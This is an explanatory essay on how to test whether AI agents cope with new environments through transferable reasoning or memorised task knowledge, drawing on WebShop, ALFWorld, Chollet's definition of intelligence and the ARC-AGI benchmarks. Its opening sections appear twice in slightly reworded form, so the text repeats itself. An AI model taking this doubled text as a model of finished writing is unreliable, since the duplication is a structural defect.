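# Does transferable reasoning explain how AI agents cope with new environments? How to test the claim

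## Two explanations of how agents cope with new environments, and what each predicts

An AI agent is a large model that acts in turns. Each turn, it receives an observation and chooses an action, until it finishes its task or runs out of turns. Most of these models are language models, which are networks that have learned to continue text and often to interpret images. Agents built on them play games, buy goods on websites and move around simulated houses, and they sometimes succeed in environments they weren't trained in.

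Researchers explain an agent's success in a new environment in two ways. One explanation is *transferable reasoning*, a procedure for working things out that the agent learned in one setting and that also works in another with different content. The rival explanation is *memorised task knowledge*, meaning stored answers, facts or action patterns tied to particular tasks or environments. If the rival explanation is right, the agent copes because the new environment resembles something in its training data.

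The difference matters most when an environment is unlike any the agent has encountered. An agent that reasons should still cope at least some of the time, while one that relies on stored knowledge should fail. That agent may have scored well in many earlier environments, and nobody could have predicted the failure from those scores.

### A shopping agent in a kitchen

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one research simulator and tested them in others. For example, they trained agents in WebShop and tested them in ALFWorld. WebShop is a text-based imitation of an online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. ALFWorld is a text-based household, where the agent moves between rooms and handles objects.

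Suppose an agent has learned to shop, and someone puts it in a kitchen and tells it to heat an apple and leave it on the table. Its *environment* consists of the states (the apple is in the fridge, the microwave is shut), the rules by which states change (a microwave heats what goes into it), the permitted actions, and the measure of success. Xi and colleagues write the rules as a transition function, which maps each state and action to the next state, and the measure of success as a reward function, which scores the finished attempt from 0 to 1. The household environment gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, while the shopping environment gives partial credit.

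The *interface* is the form in which an agent receives observations and must write its actions. The shop accepts two kinds of action, search and click. The household accepts thirteen, including go to, open, take from, heat, cool and slice. If an agent writes "grab the apple" instead of "take apple from fridge", ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens.", its response to every invalid action. The interface and the environment can vary separately. The same kitchen could be shown as a picture, and the agent could act in it with a mouse. The agent in the SIMA Team's technical report *SIMA 2* (2025) plays different games through the same interface, receiving video frames and responding with keyboard and mouse commands.

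The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies memory, tools and instructions, and passes the model's actions to the environment. It may keep the full history, a summary of it, or only the latest observation, so it determines whether the model can still see at turn fifteen that it found the first cupboard empty at turn three. A harness can also contain advice. If a developer who knows the kitchen has written "look in the fridge first" into the instructions, some of the knowledge behind a success came from the developer.

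At each turn *t* the model receives the instruction *u* and the history so far, *s*ₜ, and draws its next action from a probability distribution, π(*a*ₜ | *u*, *s*ₜ). The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine that distribution. In this set-up, an action consists of *written reasoning*, the step-by-step text also called chain of thought, followed by a command. The weights stay fixed throughout the attempt, so anything the agent learns about the kitchen during the attempt must be stored in the history.

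### How training shapes the model

A model usually goes through several kinds of training before anyone tests it in a simulated kitchen. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes recipes, product pages and game guides, and may well include material about ALFWorld, which has been public since 2020. So the shopping agent already knew a lot about kitchens before it was trained on shopping tasks.

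In *supervised fine-tuning* the model imitates example solutions, such as transcripts of a skilled player finding the right pair of shoes. In *reinforcement learning* it makes its own attempts, and training rewards those that succeed. The algorithm that Xi and colleagues use, group relative policy optimisation, works by comparison. The model attempts one task eight times. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into relative scores:

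*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two attempts succeed and six fail, the successes score about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. The weight update then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

This arithmetic treats general habits and local tricks the same way. A successful shopping attempt might include checking the product against the request, which is useful almost anywhere, and clicking the first search result, which happens to work in WebShop. Both actions share the score of the whole attempt, so the update reinforces both. The reward in WebShop therefore can't show whether the agent has learned a general skill or a local trick.

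The comparison also gives no learning signal when all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. For this reason, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, had to fine-tune their model on expert demonstrations before it could learn anything in a simulated science laboratory. This requirement is also a reason to suspect that some apparently new abilities were already in the model.

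The baseline for any claim about training is the *starting model*, the model before the training under study. A *held-out environment* is one left out of that training and used only for testing. *Transfer* means that the trained model scores above the starting model in a held-out environment. *Preservation* is a weaker result, in which the score falls but by less than it otherwise would. The two are easy to confuse because the word "generalisation" can cover both. Xi and colleagues trained two models in a shop environment and tested them in a household one. The smaller model's score rose from 13.2 to 23.1 per cent, while the larger model's fell from 26.6 to 24.1, so only the smaller one showed transfer.

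### Four kinds of newness

"It had never seen this before" can mean at least four things, and claims about agents often leave open which.

The mildest case is a new task in a known environment. The shopping agent has only looked for shoes and must now look for a lamp, but the pages, the commands and the shop's behaviour are all familiar. To test this, researchers split one environment's tasks into two sets that don't overlap, train on one and test on the other. Liu and colleagues remark that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from tests of this kind. The SIMA Team's evaluations inside its training games are similar. They start from saved positions that aren't in the training data, but the maps, menus and items stay the same.

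A new interface changes how the agent perceives or acts, but not how the environment works. The shop's "search" command might become "query", or its pages might arrive as screenshots. An agent that understands shopping can still fail because it writes commands that the software rejects.

When an environment has new rules, things look the same but behave differently, as in a kitchen where the microwave cools and the fridge heats. In most unfamiliar places, an agent's stored knowledge is merely incomplete, but in this kitchen it is misleading. Changing the rules can therefore reveal more about how an agent copes than changing the surroundings.

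A wholly new environment changes the content, interface and rules together, as the move from shop to kitchen does. Liu and colleagues call success in such an environment cross-domain generalisation, and require that no environment be used for both training and testing. This kind of test is closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to interpret because any of the changes could have lowered the score.

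The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, offers a practical criterion for whether two environments differ enough for the second to count as new. Its designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs a 100-line solver and a single 100-line program can solve both, the games are probably too alike. The criterion measures how far apart two games are, but not how far either is from the model's training data.

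Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes system-centric generalisation, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is new to both the system and its developer. The kitchen with a helpful hint in the harness meets only the weaker, system-centric standard. Chollet also grades generalisation by its reach. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known kind of task, such as the lamp in the familiar shop. Broad generalisation handles a whole family of tasks and settings, and one of his examples is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before.

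### The argument for transferable reasoning

Few people who credit an agent with general reasoning write the argument out. In premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent succeeds in a certain environment clearly more often than random action would.
2. That environment played no part in the agent's training.
3. An agent that succeeds in an environment absent from its training must bring something useful from elsewhere.
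4. What it brings is a general procedure for working things out, and not stored knowledge of similar tasks.
5. Therefore transferable reasoning explains the agent's success in that environment.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Success can be measured, but it has to be compared with the results of random actions, which occasionally win the opening levels of ARC-AGI-3's games. It is harder to establish that an environment was absent from training, because developers of the largest models rarely publish their pretraining data, and *contamination*, the presence of test material or something very similar in that data, can't be detected from the score alone. The claim that the agent must have brought something from elsewhere also has exceptions, such as an agent that learns what it needs in the new environment.

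But the weak step is premise 4, the claim that what the agent brought is a general procedure. A success in the kitchen does not show what produced it. The agent may have reasoned that a cold apple needs a source of heat and looked for one, or it may have been trained on thousands of texts in which people put food in microwaves. Both kinds of agent could issue the same commands and receive the same rewards. Their written reasoning might also match, since a model can reproduce the text of an argument it has read many times.

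What we can conclude from a score depends on how the player acquired the skill. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it, and we can safely credit the person with that ability. A chess program may play well because of its programmers' intelligence, or because it practiced more than any human could. People are tempted to infer general ability from a program's skill because the inference works for other people.

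Some sceptics make a similar mistake in reverse when they conclude from an agent's failure in the kitchen that it cannot reason. The agent may have worked out exactly what to do but kept writing "grab" instead of the required "take" until it ran out of turns.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, rather than the skill itself. He defines intelligence as this efficiency across a stated range of tasks, given the system's priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. In his words, "skill is merely the output of the process of intelligence". He argues that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" as much skill as they like while hiding how little the system generalises.

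Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of the household tasks in ALFWorld. One practised on the 2,420 training tasks that Xi and colleagues use, and the other has had no practice there. They are equally skilled, but the second reached that skill with far less experience of the environment. On Chollet's definition, it is therefore the more intelligent of the two over this range of tasks, provided that its pretraining did not contain equivalent practice.

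In his scheme, a task generates situations, scores each response and returns feedback. An "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which responds to the situations, and the system then updates itself on the feedback. His example is a training algorithm that outputs a network for playing one game. The algorithm is the intelligent system, and the network is the skill program, a frozen version of what the system can do at that task. A skill program can have some flexibility. It might handle new levels of its game, which would show how flexible that program is but would be little evidence of how quickly the system could master another game.

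Current agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. The shopping agent looks like a skill program because its weights are fixed. But if it spends its first ten turns in the kitchen finding out how things behave, writes down the rules, and follows them for the rest of the attempt, it has produced something like a new skill program.

The definition has two further limits as a tool for deciding between reasoning and memory. First, it requires a measure of prior knowledge and experience, and nobody can say how many hours of relevant kitchen experience an internet-sized collection of text contains. Second, efficiency alone doesn't reveal its cause. An agent may master the kitchen quickly because it reasons well, or because it has a huge stock of ready-made methods and picks a suitable one. Chollet presents his definition as a basis for building tests, not as the one true definition. It is most useful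 here as a reminder to check what knowledge and experience an agent already had before interpreting its score.

### Grades of memorisation

"Memorised" can also mean a range of things. The more broadly it is defined, the more plausible the memorisation account becomes, and the harder it is to distinguish from the transferable-reasoning account.

At one end, the agent uses stored answers. Its training data contained a transcript of the exact task, and it repeats the commands. Pure replay can score very well where nothing has changed. The ARC Prize Foundation published a program that gets 100 per cent on its public games by replaying recorded human moves. But replay is fragile, and fails if the apple is moved from the fridge to a drawer.

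Stored facts about an environment apply more widely, because they can help with thousands of tasks in similar places. On a task it has never met, an agent can use the facts that apples tend to be in fridges or on counters, that microwaves heat things, and perhaps that ALFWorld takes commands in the form "take X from Y". The SIMA Team included Minecraft among its held-out games partly to see how much its agent, which runs on Google's Gemini model, could rely on Gemini's prior knowledge of the game's look and vocabulary. An agent's output can also reveal stored facts. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think named the correct colours for the cells of a number grid, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. They inferred that puzzles in that format were well represented in its training data.

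Agents may also rely on stored procedures, such as "find the object, take it, carry it to the appliance, heat it, deliver it", which are not tied to a particular apple or kitchen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could acquire many such procedures. Developers ask a model to invent tasks of a given type and solve them, keep the solutions that an automatic checker accepts, train on the written reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat the process. After millions of tasks, almost any test task of that type closely resembles one in training, so the model has little left to work out during the test. The ARC Prize team believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether by accident or by design. Chollet and colleagues discuss this as "knowledge overfitting", which involves no copied answers and can happen even when the test questions are kept secret.

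Stored procedures can be more or less general. "Find it, take it, change it, deliver it" covers heating, cooling and cleaning. "List the places where the target could be, try the most likely first, cross off each one that fails" works in both the kitchen and the shop. "Guess what an action does, try it, revise the guess" covers nearly everything. A model could learn any of these methods in training and store it in its weights, and there is no obvious point at which a more general stored method stops being memory and becomes reasoning. By the definition given at the outset, the search-and-cross-off method is transferable reasoning once the agent learns it in the shop and succeeds with it in the kitchen. *Procedural knowledge*, a stored method that applies to many cases, can therefore be counted under either explanation.

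The two explanations overlap in a case from Xi and colleagues, who trained an agent to answer questions with a search engine and then tested it in WebShop. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got too many irrelevant results. After training, it searched for the key details and found the right product. One could equally call this a general skill of working out what matters in a request or a habit for using search boxes.

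I do not think the word "reasoning" is worth a fight at this point.

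## Two explanations of how agents cope with new environments, and what each predicts

An AI agent is a large model that acts in turns. Each turn, it receives an observation and chooses an action, until it finishes its task or runs out of turns. Most of these models are language models, which are networks that have learned to continue text and, in many cases, to interpret images. Agents built on them play games, buy goods on websites and move around simulated houses, and they sometimes succeed in environments they weren't trained in.

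Researchers explain agents' success in new environments in two ways. One explanation is *transferable reasoning*, a procedure for working things out that the agent learned in one setting and can use successfully in another with different content. The rival explanation is *memorised task knowledge*, meaning stored answers, facts or action patterns tied to particular tasks or environments. Under this second explanation, the agent copes with a new environment because that environment resembles something in its training data.

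The difference matters most when an agent enters an environment unlike any it has encountered. An agent that reasons should still cope at least some of the time, whereas one that relies on stored knowledge should fail, possibly after a long run of good scores elsewhere. Those scores would not have predicted the failure.

### A shopping agent in a kitchen

Two research simulators are a convenient example. WebShop is a text-based imitation of an online shop, where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. ALFWorld is a text-based household, where the agent moves between rooms and handles objects. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one simulator and tested them in others, including training in WebShop and testing in ALFWorld.

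Suppose an agent that has learned to shop is put in a kitchen and told to heat an apple and leave it on the table. Its *environment* consists of the states (the apple is in the fridge, the microwave is shut), the rules by which states change (a microwave heats what goes into it), the permitted actions, and the measure of success. Xi and colleagues represent the rules as a transition function, which maps each state and action to the next state, and the measure of success as a reward function, which scores the finished attempt between 0 and 1. Household tasks score 1 if completed and 0 otherwise, while shopping tasks can earn partial credit.

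The *interface* is the form in which an agent receives observations and must write its actions. The shop accepts two kinds of action, search and click. The household accepts thirteen, including go to, open, take from, heat, cool and slice. An agent that writes "grab the apple" where the simulator expects "take apple from fridge" gets the reply "Nothing happens.", as it does for every invalid action in ALFWorld. Interface and environment can vary separately. The same kitchen could be shown as a picture and controlled with a mouse. The game-playing agent in the SIMA Team's technical report *SIMA 2* (2025) receives every game as video frames and acts through keyboard and mouse commands, so its interface stays the same while the games change.

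The *harness* is the software between the model and the environment. It supplies memory, tools and instructions, and passes the model's actions on to the environment. It may keep the full history, a summary of it, or only the latest observation, which affects whether the model's input at turn fifteen still includes the fact that the first cupboard was empty at turn three. A harness can also contain advice. If a developer who knows the kitchen has written "look in the fridge first" into the instructions, some of the knowledge behind a success comes from the developer.

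At each turn *t*, the model receives the instruction *u* and the history so far, *s*ₜ, and draws its next action from a probability distribution, π(*a*ₜ | *u*, *s*ₜ). The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine that distribution. Each action consists of *written reasoning*, the step-by-step text also called chain of thought, followed by a command. The weights stay fixed throughout the attempt, so anything the agent learns about the kitchen during the attempt has to be stored in the history.

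### How training shapes the model

A model usually goes through several kinds of training before anyone tests it in a simulated kitchen. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes recipes, product pages and game guides, and may well include material about ALFWorld, which has been public since 2020. So the shopping agent already knew a great deal about kitchens before it was trained on shopping tasks.

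In *supervised fine-tuning* the model imitates example solutions, such as transcripts of a skilled player finding the right pair of shoes. In *reinforcement learning* it makes its own attempts, and training rewards those that succeed. The algorithm that Xi and colleagues use, group relative policy optimisation, works by comparison. The model attempts one task eight times. Each attempt *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, and the algorithm converts the rewards into relative scores:

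*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

If two attempts succeed and six fail, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then updates the weights to make the actions in the high-scoring attempts more probable and those in the low-scoring attempts less probable.

The update does not distinguish general habits from local tricks. In a successful shopping attempt, the agent might check the product against the request, which is useful almost anywhere, and click the first search result, which happens to work in WebShop. Both actions receive the score of the whole attempt, so the update reinforces both. The reward in WebShop therefore cannot show whether the agent has learned a general habit or a local trick.

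The comparison also gives the model nothing to learn from when all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. For this reason, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, had to fine-tune their model on expert demonstrations before it could learn anything in a simulated science laboratory. This requirement is also a reason to suspect that some abilities that seem new after training were already in the model.

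The baseline for any claim about training is the *starting model*, the model before the training under study. A *held-out environment* is one used only for testing, not for that training. *Transfer* means that the trained model scores above the starting model in a held-out environment. *Preservation* is a weaker result, in which the score falls, but by less than it otherwise would. The two are easily confused because both can be called "generalisation". When Xi and colleagues trained two models in a shop environment and tested them in a household one, the smaller model's score rose from 13.2 to 23.1 per cent, while the larger model's fell from 26.6 to 24.1, so only the smaller one showed transfer.

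### Four kinds of newness

"It had never seen this before" can mean at least four things, and claims about agents often leave open which.

The mildest case is a new task in a known environment. The shopping agent has only looked for shoes and now has to find a lamp, but the pages, the commands and the shop's behaviour are all familiar. Researchers test this by splitting one environment's tasks into two sets that don't overlap, training the agent on one and testing it on the other. Liu and colleagues say that much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is of this kind. The SIMA Team's evaluations inside its training games are similar. They start from saved positions that aren't in the training data, but the maps, menus and items stay the same.

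A new interface changes how the agent perceives or acts, but not how the environment works. The shop's "search" command might become "query", or its pages might arrive as screenshots. An agent that understands shopping can still fail here because it writes commands that the software rejects.

When the rules change, familiar objects behave differently, as in a kitchen where the microwave cools and the fridge heats. In most unfamiliar places an agent merely lacks the relevant knowledge, but in this kitchen its stored knowledge is wrong. Changing the rules can therefore reveal more than changing only the setting.

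A wholly new environment changes content, interface and rules together, as the move from shop to kitchen does. Liu and colleagues call success in such an environment cross-domain generalisation, and require that no environment be used for both training and testing. This kind of test is closest to what people care about, but it is also the hardest to interpret, since any of the changes could cause a drop in the score.

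The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, offers a practical criterion for whether two environments differ enough that one counts as new to an agent that knows the other. Its designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game needs a 100-line solver and one 100-line program can solve both, the games are probably too alike. The criterion measures how different two games are from each other, but not how different either is from the model's training data.

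An environment can be new to an agent without being new to its developer. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore separates system-centric generalisation, where the system has not met the situation before, from developer-aware generalisation, where neither the system nor its developer has. The kitchen with a helpful hint in the harness meets only the weaker, system-centric standard. Chollet also grades generalisation by its reach. Local generalisation covers fresh examples of a known kind of task, such as the lamp in the familiar shop. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of tasks and settings, and his examples include a robot that can make coffee in a random kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

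### The argument for transferable reasoning

Few people who credit an agent with general reasoning write the argument out. In premises, it runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent succeeds in a certain environment clearly more often than random action would.
2. That environment played no part in the agent's training.
3. An agent that succeeds in an environment absent from its training must bring something useful from elsewhere.
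4. What it brings is a general procedure for working things out, and not stored knowledge of similar tasks.
5. Therefore transferable reasoning explains the agent's success in that environment.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Success can be measured, provided someone also measures how well random actions do, since they occasionally win the opening levels of ARC-AGI-3's games. Absence from training is harder to establish. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their pretraining data, and a score alone doesn't show whether there was *contamination*, the presence of test material or something very similar in that data. The claim that the agent must have brought something from elsewhere has exceptions, such as an agent that learns what it needs on the spot.

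But the weak step is premise 4, the claim that the agent brought a general procedure with it. A success in the kitchen does not show what produced it. The agent may have reasoned that a cold apple needs a source of heat and looked for one, or it may have repeated a pattern from the many training texts in which people put food in microwaves. Either way, it could issue the same commands and receive the same reward. Even the written reasoning might match, since a model can reproduce an argument that appeared many times in its training data.

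People are tempted to infer general ability from skill because the inference works for humans. In Chollet's example of chess, nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. A chess program may play well because of its programmers' intelligence or because it has practiced more than any human could. The same score can therefore support different conclusions about general ability, depending on how the player acquired the skill.

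Some sceptics make a similar mistake when they conclude from an agent's failure in the kitchen that it cannot reason. The agent may have worked out exactly what to do but kept writing "grab" instead of the required "take" until it ran out of turns.

### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Chollet's proposed remedy is to measure intelligence instead of skill, which he calls "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across a stated range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. He objects that unlimited priors or training data let developers "buy" as much skill as they like, which hides how little the system generalises.

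Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of the household tasks in ALFWorld. One practised on the 2,420 ALFWorld training tasks that Xi and colleagues use, and the other had no practice there. The two are equally skilled, but the second reached that skill with far less experience of the household. It is therefore more intelligent over this range of tasks, provided that its pretraining did not include equivalent practice.

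In Chollet's formal version of the idea, a task generates situations, scores each response and returns feedback. An "intelligent system" produces a "skill program" that responds to the situations, and the system then updates itself on the feedback. In his example, a training algorithm outputs a network for playing one game. The algorithm is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program, a frozen version of what the system can do at that task. A skill program can be somewhat flexible. It might handle new levels of its game, which would show how flexible that program is but give little evidence of how quickly the system could master another game.

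Current agents don't fit neatly into this scheme. The shopping agent looks like a skill program because its weights are fixed. But suppose it spends its first ten turns in the kitchen learning how things behave, writes down the rules, and follows them for the rest of the attempt. It has then produced something like a new skill program without changing its weights.

The definition has two further limits as a tool for deciding between reasoning and memory. First, applying it requires measuring prior knowledge and experience, and nobody can say how many hours of relevant kitchen experience an internet-sized collection of text contains. Second, efficiency can have more than one cause. An agent may master the kitchen quickly because it reasons well, or because it has a huge stock of ready-made methods and picks a suitable one. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the one true one, and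 presents it as something to build tests on. Its main use in judging agents is as a reminder to consider what knowledge and experience an agent already had before interpreting its score.

### Grades of memorisation

"Memorised" can also be read narrowly or broadly. The broader the reading, the more plausible the memorisation account becomes, and the harder it is to distinguish from the transferable reasoning account.

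At one end, the agent relies on stored answers: its training data contained a transcript of the same task, and it repeats the commands. Replay can score very well where nothing has changed. The ARC Prize Foundation published a program that gets 100 per cent on the foundation's public games by replaying human moves. But replay is fragile, and it fails if the apple is moved from the fridge to a drawer.

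Stored facts about an environment apply more widely, to thousands of tasks in the same sort of place. On a task it has never met, the agent can still use the facts that apples tend to be in fridges or on counters, that microwaves heat things, and perhaps that ALFWorld takes commands in the form "take X from Y". The SIMA Team included Minecraft among its held-out games partly to see how far its agent could rely on prior knowledge of the game's look and vocabulary from Gemini, the Google model it runs on. A model's output can also reveal stored facts. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the cells of a number grid by the correct colours, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. They inferred that puzzles in that format were well represented in its training data.

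An agent may also rely on stored procedures, such as "find the object, take it, carry it to the appliance, heat it, deliver it", which apply to any apple in any kitchen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could acquire many such procedures. Developers ask a model to invent tasks of a given type, have it solve them, keep the solutions that an automatic checker accepts, train on the written reasoning behind those solutions, and repeat the process. After millions of tasks, almost any test task of that type closely resembles one from training, so the model has little left to work out during the test. Chollet and colleagues discuss this as "knowledge overfitting", and believe that overlap of this general sort has affected ARC Prize's two earlier benchmarks, by accident or by design. It can happen without copied answers, even when the test questions are kept secret.

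A stored procedure can be more or less general. "Find it, take it, change it, deliver it" covers heating, cooling and cleaning. "List the places where the target could be, try the most likely first, cross off each one that fails" works in both the kitchen and the shop. "Guess what an action does, try it, revise the guess" covers nearly everything. A model could learn any of these methods in training and store it in its weights, and there is no obvious point at which a stored method stops being memory and becomes reasoning as it gets more general. If the agent learns to search and cross off places in the shop and then succeeds with that method in the kitchen, the method counts as transferable reasoning, whether or not it is stored. *Procedural knowledge*, a stored method that applies to many cases, therefore falls under both accounts.

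Both explanations can fit the same behaviour, as a case from Xi and colleagues shows. They trained an agent to answer questions with a search engine and then tested it in WebShop. Before training, the model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant items. The trained agent searched for the key details and found the right product. This could be described as a general skill of working out what matters in a request or as a habit for using search boxes. Arguing over the word "reasoning" will not settle which description to choose, but we can test how far the behaviour transfers and what makes it fail.

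### Who leans which way

Published statements from 2025 and 2026 lean in both directions, though hardly anyone holds either account in its pure form.

Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) leans towards transferable reasoning. It says that the agent can carry concepts across games, such as from "mining" in one to "harvesting" in another, and that this ability brings its performance much closer to a human player's. François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, leans the other way. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he told a workshop that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues added that how well current models reason depends on how well their knowledge covers the domain, while human reasoning does not depend on this. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the models remain bound to task-specific training,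 which once covered the task data itself and now covers "task-specific reasoning chains". Even so, both ARC Prize papers credit the models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems for which they have no ready method.

The leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model turning unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules and its own shorthand for tracking the state of play, which is hard to describe as recall. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is, which he regards as the key question.

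Evidence from studies that train agents partly supports each explanation. Xi and colleagues connect weak transfer with differences in background knowledge and interface, as the memorisation account predicts. Liu and colleagues found that similarity of text between environments mattered less than how much information the agent had to process and how much planning it had to do in the training environment, which counts against the view that agents rely only on stored facts.

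### Other causes of success

An agent may also learn what it needs within the episode, that is, during the attempt itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists what this involves in its games: exploring an unfamiliar interface, inferring rules from sparse feedback, testing hypotheses, recovering from wrong assumptions, and carrying lessons from one level to the next. If the shopping agent learns this way that the microwave cools, it learned that fact in the kitchen but already had the method for finding it out. Learning within the episode may therefore be the best example of transferable reasoning. But an agent with enough turns can also succeed without such reasoning, by trying every command on every object until something works, and only a count of its actions will show that it did so.

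A helpful harness is another possible explanation for an agent's success in a new environment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the harness retained the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories, with the model unchanged. This kind of memory lets a model use an ability it already has, while a developer's hints about the kitchen substitute for that ability. The score alone doesn't show which kind of help the agent received.

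Finally, two environments may share all or part of an interface. Skill with a search box, or with a keyboard and mouse, will help in any environment that uses them, whatever else has changed. Experience with one interface can also hurt performance in another. Xi and colleagues found that an agent trained in BabyAI, a simulated grid world that lists the available actions at each step, came to depend on the list and did much worse in the shop, which doesn't provide one.

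### What each account predicts

A single score can't distinguish between the two explanations, so a test has to make a change whose effect they predict differently and keep everything else the same. Five such changes are possible in the kitchen.

The simplest change is to the content, where the task asks for a mug instead of an apple and the rooms are rearranged, but the rules and commands stay the same. This defeats stored answers but little else. Renaming objects is a deeper change. If the apple is called a "dax", the agent can't use what it knows about apples. An agent that reasons will do worse too, because names help it guess where to look, so the size of the drop matters, and so does any recovery in later turns. If the rules change so that the microwave cools food, almost any agent asked to heat an apple will still try the microwave first, so the useful evidence is what it does after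 the apple comes out cold.

Switching off the written reasoning tests whether the agent's performance depends on that text. A model can work some things out without writing them down, so unchanged performance doesn't rule out reasoning. Written text can also help a model recall stored facts, so a drop in performance doesn't establish that the model was reasoning. Training elsewhere means training in the shop, testing in the kitchen and comparing the result with the starting model. A gain in the kitchen supports transferable reasoning only after accounting for the interface the two environments share.

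The table below gives stored procedures a separate column because they lead to the same result as reasoning on several tests. A real agent may also mix methods, using stored facts to find the apple and reasoning to cope with the odd microwave. Its results will then fall between the predictions in the columns.

| Change | If transferable reasoning does the work | If stored answers or facts do the work | If stored procedures do the work |
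|---|---|---|---|
| New content | The score holds | Stored answers fail; stored facts still help if the new objects are common ones | The score holds while the same sequence of steps fits |
| Renamed objects | A modest drop, with recovery once the agent learns the names | A large drop with little recovery | A modest drop if the procedure depends on what objects do, a large one if it depends on their names |
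| Changed rules | Early errors, then a new plan that fits the feedback | The agent repeats actions that suited the old rules | The score holds where the old order of steps still works and falls where the task needs a new order |
| Reasoning switched off | A large drop, largest where the environment is least familiar | Little change | A drop on long tasks, little change on short routine ones |
| Training elsewhere | A gain over the starting model, even where content and interface both differ | No gain, or a loss | A gain only where the held-out environment calls for the same procedure |

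## Check that the environment is new to the model

All five changes are hard to interpret if testers don't know what the model's training data contained. Suppose the shopping agent's score in the kitchen rises after it trains in the shop. If its pretraining included ALFWorld transcripts, the shop training may only have prompted the agent to use what it had learned from them. Testers should therefore first check whether the environment is new to the model. This takes fairly little work, since most versions of the check need only the finished model and some tasks.

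A model may already have seen the answers to the test tasks, facts about the environment, or thousands of other tasks of the same type. The usual checks can reveal a good deal about whether it has seen the answers, less about the facts, and much less about the similar tasks.

### Hidden tests

Keeping the test tasks secret helps keep their answers out of training, but this is difficult because anyone who tests a commercial model normally sends the tasks to a company's servers. Chollet and colleagues therefore divide the hidden puzzles of their ARC-AGI-2 benchmark into two sets. They have sent 120 "semi-private" puzzles to commercial models, accepting some risk that these have leaked, and they keep another 120 fully private for the final scoring of a competition. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs its private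 tasks only with providers that retain no data.

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so studying some of them isn't supposed to help with the rest. People see the grids as coloured squares, but models receive them as rows of digits. Gemini 3 Deep Think's prompt didn't mention the colours, yet the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the correct ARC colours for 3 and 6. A model that knew the ten colours but had to guess which digit stood for each would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

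The model could have become familiar with ARC from the public puzzles alone, so its knowledge of the colours isn't evidence that a hidden puzzle leaked. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues believe the familiarity helps the model but say they can't measure how much.

Their larger worry is knowledge overfitting, which secrecy doesn't prevent. If the same people design the public and hidden puzzles in the same way, the two sets are statistically interchangeable, and a model that has practised enough on the public set is prepared for the hidden one. In the 2025 competition, for example, the winning team, NVARC, trained its system heavily on artificial puzzles and solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles without ever seeing them. Keeping the puzzles hidden stops a model from storing the answers, but not from storing procedures for finding them. The same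 limit applies to the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3.

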